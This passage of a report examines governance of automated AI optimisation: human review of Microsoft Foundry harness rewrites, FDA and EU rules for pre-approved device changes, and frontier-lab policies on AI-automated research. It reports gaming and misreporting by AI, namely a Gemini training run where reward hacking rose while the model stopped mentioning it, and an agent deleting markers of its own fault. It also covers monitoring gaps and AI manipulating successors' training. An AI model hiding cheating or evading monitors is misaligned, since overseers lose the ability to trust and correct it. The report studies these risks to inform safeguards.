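The $3,000 limit is also still a sentence in the instructions, which the next search may rewrite. The company would be safer if its booking system refused any trip above the limit that had no recorded approval. The optimiser could then look for instructions that help the agent ask for approval at the right time, and a bad rewrite would cause delays instead of unauthorised spending.

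### Who releases the winner, and how to undo it

In Foundry, developers decide whether to release a candidate version. Microsoft tells them to check what changed, why the optimiser proposed it and whether the improvement is real. They can reject the candidate and search again, or apply it to their project with one command and deploy it with another. Foundry keeps the earlier version, so developers can return to it if the new one performs badly.

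Microsoft includes the human step because its engineers have seen the reflector propose changes that passed every test but made the agent worse on requests outside the test set. Real use produces a wider range of requests than any test suite, and as of June a new version replaced the old one for all users at once. Microsoft was working on a gradual release that would send a fraction of requests to the new version and compare the results.

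Rolling back restores the old instructions, but it cannot undo a trip already taken. It also depends on someone noticing the fault, as the finance department did in Microsoft's example. A gradual release would reduce the harm from a bad version, but if the violation is serious, even a small fraction of real requests may be too many to expose to it.

The article describes no second approver, so the developer who starts a search can also release the winning candidate. That developer may know little about travel policy. A finance manager would be better able to judge whether $3,000 is the right limit, and the company could require the manager's consent whenever a candidate changes a rule finance is responsible for.

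Microsoft also planned to let the optimiser choose an agent's knowledge sources and tools. Praxa does not let its optimiser change tools, and tools that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. If Microsoft follows the plan, reviewers will need to check what a candidate can access as well as its instructions.

Some systems choose what to release by score alone. *ActiveSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from a team that includes Microsoft researchers, presents a method for choosing which training tasks the optimiser learns from next. With this method, the share of held-out Terminal-Bench tasks solved was 80.0 per cent, compared with 72.5 per cent for the same optimiser with a fixed task order. When the search ends, the method returns the harness that scored best on a separate development set. Using separate tasks protects against overfitting, but they measure the same kind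 of success as the training tasks. If the score leaves out a rule, neither the search nor the final selection takes that rule into account. An organisation therefore needs to base its release decision on something other than what the optimiser was maximising.

ActiveSaddler also shows how easily a designer can restrict an optimiser's sessions. It divides the work into sessions that classify failures, rate them and decide what to try next. Each session works through a command tool that accepts only the commands on that session's list. Park and colleagues use these limits to keep their records in order, but a team could restrict access to permission files in the same way.

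### Limits of human approval

Human release depends on reviewers having the time, independence and information to say no. Time is the easiest to plan for. Microsoft's article uses the example of a team with up to 20 agents. If each agent produced one winning candidate a week and a proper review took an hour, the team would spend up to 20 hours a week on reviews, which is a heavy but manageable load. If each search tried sixty candidates, reviewing them all would take sixty times as long, and few reviewers could stay attentive. It therefore makes sense to have people approve what goes into use and keep them out of the individual rounds.

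Even with few reviews, approval can become a habit. A reviewer in Foundry sees the top-ranked candidate listed with its measured gain. Rejecting it means giving up that gain because of a risk that no test has shown, and earlier candidates probably caused no trouble. Rubber-stamping is therefore a reasonable worry, but its rate has not been measured. Microsoft does not report how many candidates developers reject or how many bad ones they catch, and Praxa's review step has no record at all.

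Wahi plants an unpassable test case in each suite to expose cheating. An organisation could similarly measure how often its reviewers catch harmful changes by having a manager occasionally plant one among the real candidates, in a system that cannot deploy it. The share caught would show whether the approvals are an effective check. Measuring this would take time, because a reviewer who catches all of 20 planted changes could still be missing as many as 14 per cent of harmful changes, at 95 per cent confidence.

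Some changes are also hard to judge by reading. Xue and Yang recorded every version in eight pairs of searches, each comparing SkillOpt with their own method, which gives the optimiser more freedom. In all eight pairs, their method's largest single edit rewrote a greater share of the text and touched a greater share of the sections than SkillOpt's. Reviewers therefore tend to have longer changes to read when the optimiser has more freedom.

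The size of a change is a poor predictor of its effect. In one pair, the two searches took very different routes but produced skills that had the same score and agreed on 90 per cent of the test items. Across all eight pairs, the correlation between differences in the final texts and differences in the agents' results was only 0.31. Eight pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and these were skill documents, not permission code. But the result fits the earlier cases, in which deleting a few lines of tax rules did more damage than a long rewrite might have done. Length is therefore the wrong basis for deciding how closely to review a change.

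Code can be even harder to review. EvoTrias improved the search program in OR-Tools, an open-source collection of about 680,000 lines of code, by producing a patch that a developer can apply to the original. The relevant logic is spread over several functions and files, so a reviewer would need to understand much of that logic to know what the patch does besides raising the score.

Some design choices make review easier. The free optimiser in Xue and Yang's study often rewrote its own earlier edits, so comparing the final text with the last approved version would spare the reviewer much of the back-and-forth. HarnessOpt puts major changes behind switches, so a reviewer can turn one off and see what difference it makes. HarnessBank labels each change with the failure it should fix, but these labels are a language model's guesses. On AppWorld, the optimiser mistook a limit of the model's ability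 for missing knowledge, and the target task failed in all 24 attempts both before and after the change. Reviewers should therefore check the stated reason against the runs.

Reducing what reviewers have to look for is the most effective way to save their attention. If the shop keeps its permission check, spending limit and logs in a fixed kernel, reviewers no longer have to search every prompt and script for a change that weakens them. An automatic comparison can send any proposal to change the kernel to the person responsible for the affected rule. Ordinary improvements can then go through a lighter review, and the limits on the payment card and database password still apply if the reviewer misses something.

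## Medical devices and high-risk systems: changes approved in advance

Makers of medical devices have less freedom than companies that write their own release rules and can waive them. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a significantly changed version of a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that, under this system, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. This suits a hip implant better than AI software, which its makers expect to keep improving.

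The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, or PCCP. A manufacturer applying to sell a device describes a range of future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The European Union's AI Act contains a similar arrangement.

### What a plan contains

In December 2022, Congress provided the legal basis for approving changes in advance by adding section 515C (21 U.S.C. 360e-4) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a change to a device needs no new application if it is consistent with an authorised plan. The device must be safe and effective without any of the changes, so a manufacturer can't get a weak product authorised by promising to improve it later.

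The section also guards against gradual decline. Manufacturers bring most AI devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an older device, called the predicate. The predicate must be the version that the FDA originally authorised, not one changed under a plan. Otherwise manufacturers could compare each new device with one that had already drifted from its authorised version.

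The FDA issued the current guidance in August 2025, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) reported in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends the same three parts as the FDA's edition of December 2024, which describes them in detail:

1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes. It states how often it expects to make them, whether a person or software will apply them, and whether every device will change in the same way.
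2. **Modification protocol.** This sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and inform users. It includes acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The protocol works much like an acceptance gate. The FDA recommends keeping test data away from the people developing the model, and comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. If a change fails the acceptance criteria, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. It may repeat the test if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Without that condition, an automated search could repeat a failed test until a bad candidate passed by luck.

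The FDA will also consider plans that let software make changes without human involvement. It suggests that manufacturers define "boundaries or guardrails" for such updates and discuss them with the agency before submitting an application.

The guidance is only advice, but an authorised plan has legal force. Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", the legal terms for a product that a company may not sell, and the FDA can respond by seizing the device or seeking an injunction. These penalties give the manufacturer a strong reason to build a technical check that stops an optimiser from deploying a forbidden version, since the penalties can't do that themselves.

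### How Fibresolve changed under its plan

Imvaria's Fibresolve analyses CT scans of the lungs and reports whether they suggest idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs for no known reason. Doctors consider the result alongside other evidence. The FDA authorised the original version in 2024. According to the FDA database, Imvaria applied for clearance of a version with a change control plan on 30 June 2025 and received it on 7 November.

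Under the FDA's decision summary (2025), Imvaria may alter the model's architecture, train it on new data, or add inputs such as the patient's age, sex and lung-function results, provided that the software still uses the scan. Performance must be non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a set margin. The device remains intended for the same disease, patients and doctors.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under the plan. (The paper dates the plan to the original authorisation, but the FDA's summary says it was added in the 2025 application.) Version 2 adds a second model that uses age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath). If that measurement is missing, the software falls back on version 1.

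The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software does not flag.

| Measure | Fixed requirement | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Significantly above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
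| Specificity | Significantly above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 also had to be non-inferior to version 1 on both measures, with a margin of 10 percentage points. If S₁ and S₂ are the two versions' sensitivities, the requirement is

lower confidence limit of (S₂ − S₁) > −0.10

and the same applies to specificity. The lower limits were −0.012 and −0.005, so version 2 passed easily.

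The fixed requirements were much stricter in this case than the 10-point margin. At a significance level of 5 per cent, a version has to flag at least 33 of the 83 people with the disease to show that its sensitivity is above 30 per cent. It has to leave at least 184 of the other 217 unflagged to show that its specificity is above 80 per cent. Version 1 correctly flagged 34 and correctly left 188 unflagged, so an update could lose at most one correct detection and add at most four false alarms and still pass. The fixed requirements were therefore the main protection against decline, as they can be in an automated search.

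Version 2 detected three more patients and raised three fewer false alarms, differences that could easily be due to chance. The study therefore supports the view that the update did no serious harm, but it is weak evidence of an improvement. Both versions detected only 11.8 per cent of cases among patients whose lungs still worked well, who tend to be at an earlier stage of the disease. Several of the researchers work for Imvaria, including its chief executive.

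The plan also carried over some problems with the original standard. In its review of the first version, *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the FDA disagreed with how the company had chosen its main measures of success. The company had compared specificity with a fixed value and sensitivity with a panel of experts who followed strict criteria, and the FDA thought both comparisons favoured the device. The scans dated from 2005 to 2018 and might not represent those from modern equipment. The FDA authorised the device for a "small probable benefit" and required a further study after it went on sale.

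Version 2 was also tested on those old scans. No patient in the test set was in the training data, but the developers already knew how version 1 had performed on it. With a single planned update, this probably matters little. If an optimiser tried sixty candidates and kept the one with the best result on those 300 patients, the test set would no longer be held out. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent developers from learning too much from repeated use of the same test data.

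### Which changes need a new application

Fibresolve's instructions warn doctors not to use it to rule out the disease. To sell it for that purpose, Imvaria would need to submit a new application, however well the new version performed, because the intended use would have changed. The same would apply if Imvaria wanted to include children. The FDA clearance letter requires a new application for any departure from the plan that makes a major change to the intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

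One hypothetical example in the guidance is especially relevant to automated search. A hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. After retraining, the manufacturer discovers that the model can also predict instability before it begins. This could be valuable, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer has to apply again before advertising the new ability.

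In another example, software recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer makes a change that its plan allows, but can't use the planned method for deciding which answers are correct and substitutes another. This too requires a new application, because the plan limits how a company may test a change as well as what it may change. For an optimiser, the equivalent would be replacing the evaluator with a more convenient one.

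### How many devices have plans

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4 per cent) had a predetermined change control plan, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share among devices from 2024, with plans for 28 of 168 (16.7 per cent). *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of which were cleared in 2025.

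These counts are inconsistent, because the 28 devices from 2024 and the 22 from 2025 add up to more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found over three years. Poor records may explain part of the discrepancy, because the radiology review found that the FDA's database did not match the device's own summary in 9 of 34 cases. On any of these counts, most AI devices have no plan, although plans are becoming more common in radiology.

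Public information about the plans is also often incomplete. Dabek and colleagues found that 72 per cent of the summaries covered all four elements they looked for: the changes, the protocol, how users would learn of updates, and the impact assessment. In the radiology review, the summaries scored an average of 5 out of 8. None described continuous monitoring of performance or the conditions that would trigger retraining. Companies may have given the FDA these details privately, but hospitals can't check them.

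All three studies count or describe plans but do not measure whether updates made under them helped or harmed patients. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, an article for the medical device industry, notes that there is little evidence on whether the plans save manufacturers as much time as they hoped. The Fibresolve study provides more direct evidence, but it covers only one update to one device.

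### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as most diagnostic software, and AI used in listed areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and education. Before selling such a system, the provider (normally the company that markets it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

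Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification.

The same article has a special rule for systems that "continue to learn" after they go on the market. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Point 2(f) of Annex IV requires this description to detail the planned changes and include the technical measures that will keep the system compliant as it changes.

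Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become part of its later inputs. For example, a diagnostic assistant might suggest pneumonia too often. If busy doctors accept some of the wrong suggestions and the optimiser treats accepted diagnoses as correct, the next version will score better if it repeats the mistake. The provider could prevent this by testing against diagnoses confirmed by laboratory results or later examinations.

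Under Article 25 of the Act, a customer such as a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Breaking those duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

The European arrangement gives outsiders less control over some products than the American one does. An independent organisation called a notified body assesses most diagnostic software, but providers of most systems in the listed areas, such as recruitment software, assess themselves. Such a company can therefore both write the list of permitted changes and decide that it is adequate, which leaves authorities to find any problem later.

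These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 amendments, part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market when the duties begin to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so frequent automatic updates could end the exemption.

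In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act under which most of these requirements would not apply directly. EU medical device law already requires a notified body to approve changes to many devices if the changes could affect safety or performance, and it applies whatever happens to the AI Act's timetable.

### A diagnostic assistant rewritten overnight

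Suppose a company sells hospitals an assistant that uses a language model to read chest scans and patients' notes, and then suggests diagnoses. The harness contains a prompt and tool rules, such as when the assistant must fetch a patient's earlier scans. Every night an optimiser tests new prompts and rules and deploys the highest-scoring version before the morning shift. The table shows how three of its changes would probably fare, assuming the EU rules already apply.

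| Overnight change | Under FDA rules | Under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt asks for shorter explanations | No new application if the plan covers the edit and it passes the tests, or if it could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness | No new assessment if the documentation covers the edit or it doesn't affect compliance |
| The assistant stops fetching earlier scans, which saves time | New application, unless the plan covers this change and it passes the tests | New assessment if accuracy suffers and the provider had not planned the change |
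| The assistant begins to recommend treatment | New application, because the intended use has changed | New assessment, because the intended purpose has changed |

The first change needs as much testing as the others, even though it affects only the wording.

In the United States, the company clearly needs authorisation before it releases a significant change outside its plan, and the FDA will consider plans for automatic updates. It is unclear how much freedom the agency would give a prompt optimiser, because much of the guidance deals with retraining a model on new data and doesn't discuss prompts or tool rules. There was also no precedent as of June 2026, when the Congressional Research Service reported that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI.

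In its letter to Imvaria, the FDA points out that manufacturers have to review and approve design changes, and document the approvals, even when a change needs no new application. The safer reading is that a qualified person should approve each nightly version, although a company might argue that it approved all the changes in advance when it approved the optimiser and its limits. Under the safer reading, the optimiser could search overnight, but releases would have to wait until morning.

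EU law clearly requires a new assessment after an unplanned change of purpose and allows providers to plan some changes in advance. It is less clear whether a system "continues to learn" if its prompt changes but the model's weights do not. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes such learning as automatically adapting how functions are carried out, which seems to include rewriting a prompt. Even on a narrower reading, a planned edit might not need reassessment, because the definition of substantial modification covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan. The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification, but courts will ultimately decide what the term means.

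A plan that simply allowed "improvements to the prompt" would satisfy neither law. A more convincing plan would let the optimiser reword explanations and reorder the steps of a case, but keep the list of diseases, the warnings, the required look-ups and the logging code in the fixed kernel. It would set minimum sensitivity and specificity for each important disease, measured on confirmed cases that the optimiser never sees. If no candidate met these minimums, the hospital would keep the last version that had met them.

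### Slow approval and open-ended search

Critics of approval in advance usually complain that it is slow. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) note in *Predetermined Change Control Plans* that approval for AI devices sometimes takes more than a year, and that manufacturers may have to apply repeatedly as they update their software. An optimiser, by contrast, can produce a new version every night. Delay can also harm patients if the version awaiting approval would have caught diseases that the current one misses, or fixed a dangerous fault.

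A change control plan partly answers this complaint, because the manufacturer waits once for a whole range of changes. Fibresolve's review took 130 days. If a separate application for each update took about as long, the plan would save waiting time from the second update. But the manufacturer has to predict its updates well, and the low number of plans suggests that many manufacturers either can't do so or don't think it worthwhile. Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible "missed opportunity" and conclude that unidentified barriers exist.

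The complaint that plans are too narrow is stronger for open-ended search, which is useful partly because it finds changes that nobody thought of. The FDA recommends that a plan list a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. In Meta-Harness's run on command-line tasks, the best change was an inventory of installed tools, which few engineers would have listed before the search began. The same difficulty arises in medicine with the hospital monitor that learns to predict instability.

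Plans can be broader, though. Fibresolve's plan allows Imvaria to change the model's architecture without naming the new one in advance. This breadth is reasonable because the device gives one of two answers, which the company can check against known diagnoses. An assistant that writes free text can fail in many more ways, so an equally broad plan would need far more testing. Under the FDA guidance, more comprehensive tests can support a broader set of changes.

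The restrictions apply only to what the company releases, so an optimiser can explore freely in the company's laboratory, using data that the company is allowed to use. If it makes an unexpected discovery, the company can submit that as a new application. This delays discoveries outside the plan, which seems acceptable when nobody has yet worked out how to test them. The delay is harder to justify for small, well-understood improvements, so a good plan should cover those.

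The Congressional Research Service reports that some groups want the law to provide new powers to monitor AI devices after sale, while others consider the existing powers flexible enough. The FDA recently refused a request to waive premarket review for software that helps radiologists detect disease. The radiology review interprets this as a sign that the agency prefers change control plans, and argues that the FDA should require manufacturers to publish how they monitor performance and what triggers retraining. With such records, the agency could widen permissions for manufacturers whose earlier updates had worked and narrow them where performance had fallen.

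## Frontier laboratories: company rules on training and automated AI research

Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, largely write their own rules for changing those models. Some rules limit what training may optimise. Others set out what a company will do once AI models speed up AI research by helping to build their successors.

### Keeping the model's reasoning out of the score

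Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers or a second model can check this text for signs of reward hacking, such as a plan to print a test's expected result without doing the calculation. To preserve this check, Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, although training can still penalise a bad answer.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that accidentally broke this rule. A penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts less but did not take fewer of them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent rarer, while signs of hacking in the solutions became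 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If these figures all describe the same solutions, there were 1,260 hacks at the end of the run for every 1,000 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from 112 to about 459, while mentioned ones fell only from 888 to about 801. A team that judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have seen a large improvement even though cheating increased.

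A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut, which may mean losing the reward for finishing the task, or by taking the shortcut without writing about it. Node 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine similarly kept its fault and removed the markers that revealed it.

This is a good reason to ban the penalty outright instead of looking for a suitable weight. Developers can usually adjust a weight after looking at the results, but this penalty spoils the text they would use to judge them, so a weight that is far too high can look like a success. A ban is also easy to build into the training software, because the program that prepares each answer for grading can remove the reasoning first. Nobody at Google chose to break the rule, which suggests that a written instruction to staff is not enough.

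The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. But one comparison cannot show how large the effect would be in a bigger model or with a lighter penalty, which might reduce some cheating before the model learned to hide it.

The ban also doesn't guarantee informative reasoning, since the model already left about one hack in nine unmentioned at the start. Cheng adds that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so they may be able to leave out a plan even if no penalty has taught them to. Anthropic has also exposed reasoning to grading pressure, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists among the matters in the company's August 2026 report.

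### Thresholds for automated AI research

Laboratories also need rules for AI agents that write code, run experiments and help design the next model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that automating this work could make other dangerous capabilities develop very quickly. The agents could also manipulate the training of their successors, or the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

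Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Its threshold for automated research can be met in either of two ways:

1. Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
2. The pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation.

For the second, Anthropic must observe or expect a pace at least twice what it would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest it has sustained without such help. Automation must plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

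Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold:

- normal pace: 3 × 3 = 9 times in a year
- doubled pace: 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year

This is harder to achieve than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort may not produce twice the progress.

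OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contain similar thresholds. Google calls its own Critical Capability Levels. The 2025 editions of both frameworks differ from Anthropic's policy in what a company must do after crossing a threshold.

| Framework | Trigger | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all its researchers, or doubles the pace of progress | Security research, logging, alignment tests and published reports with outside review | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
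| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security controls | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | No further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | The same |
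| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI substantially speeds up progress, or could fully automate any Google team working on AI | Stronger security, and a safety review before launch or large-scale internal use | Company governance bodies |

Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of pace, comes earlier than OpenAI's critical level, a fivefold increase, but crossing it has milder consequences. OpenAI's critical level required the company to stop development until it had specified the safeguards in writing.

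Anthropic's policy used to be closer to this. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was well below the relevant threshold or the required safeguards were in place. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not prepare adequate safeguards in time.

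Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are much stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For automated research, Anthropic recommends that a developer show that even its most privileged employees, including the chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe.

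Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models. It also promises to delay if all relevant competitors can make a strong argument that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions.

### How much of the research people still steer

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. It estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Faster growth in computing power does not explain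 the acceleration.

The overall estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this may mean that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

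In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI had automated some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind's internal index of model capability had also risen at a steady rate. A month later, however, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, had said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

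The 88 per cent figure and METR's estimate measure different things. A researcher who once wrote one change a day might now direct agents that write ten, and every change would still count as steered by a person. The figure also does not measure how closely people steer. One engineer may rewrite a faulty experiment, while another types a one-sentence instruction and accepts whatever the agent produces.

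A related weakness is that the thresholds measure what AI could replace or how much it speeds up progress, not whether people still understand and control the work. For example, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy excludes a case in which AI dramatically speeds up research but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace constant. This exclusion fits Anthropic's aim of detecting runaway acceleration. But in such a case agents could be doing most of the research, with few people able to follow it, without necessarily meeting either threshold.

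### What happened when Anthropic met its threshold

In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below twofold and it described a figure above twofold as plausible. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

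METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking that it had not. The possible analyses give results from 1.1 to 2.9, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little. Whoever interprets the evidence therefore has considerable discretion over when the rule applies.

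On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based the decision on expected future models and the company's overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself.

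Acting on expectations is sensible because benchmark results measure models that earlier research produced, and Anthropic admits that it has previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But the public cannot check Anthropic's forecast, because the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

The policy's main plan at this threshold, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", is to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by employees or AI agents, and training that conflicts with the company's published principles for Claude. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and an internal team that finds more ways around its safeguards than participants in its public bug bounty programmes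 do. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed a similar goal in October for internal testing of its safeguards against biological weapons.

Like the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, these logs would help only after an agent had acted, and a model searching them can miss things. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers controls that can block an action in advance, including sandboxes, reviews of code changes and classifiers. These are closer to a fixed kernel, if the agents cannot edit them. However, the controls have had gaps. Mowshowitz lists a case from the report of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

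On 30 November, Anthropic went further than its plan for the threshold. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The policy does not require a pause solely because the threshold is crossed, though Anthropic had written that it would strongly consider one. Pausing general release also need not affect the use of models inside the company, where the automated research takes place.

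### Outside reviewers

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a risk report covers models past the automated-research threshold and has redactions that prevent readers from judging its conclusions. Anthropic chooses the reviewers with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive a nearly complete copy of the report.

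METR was already reviewing Anthropic's reports before the company crossed the threshold. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined whether models with harmful aims could cause a catastrophe. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

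This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but did not, and it made no redactions. Allowing such a critical review to be published counts in Anthropic's favour, but a reviewer may still hesitate over what to write when the company can suppress the work.

For the study of acceleration, METR had much more access but still could not use Anthropic's systems or unreleased models freely. It published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, since publishing a faster research method could make the problem worse. But the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the question that matters most. METR could still disclose that the redactions existed and describe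 what kinds of evidence they covered.

Laboratories have begun to place outside reviewers inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as participants. They publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

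Embedded reviewers can compare what a company has written with what its staff and agents do, which an outsider with only a finished report cannot. They can also follow a fast-moving project between reports. But these arrangements let them publish without giving them power to stop a training run or a release. Reviewers may also grow sympathetic to colleagues they see every day, and the companies can decide whether to continue the arrangement. METR has also tried a different approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and so depends less on any one company's view of the risk.

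### What California's SB 53 enforces

GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for laws such as California's SB 53. Since January 2026, this law has applied to developers that train very large models, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law also forbids materially false statements about compliance and protects employees who report serious dangers.

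The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's funds on hand at $131 billion, so the maximum penalty for one violation would be less than 0.001 per cent of that. A lawsuit could still harm a company in other ways, for instance by forcing it to reveal that it had misled customers or investors.

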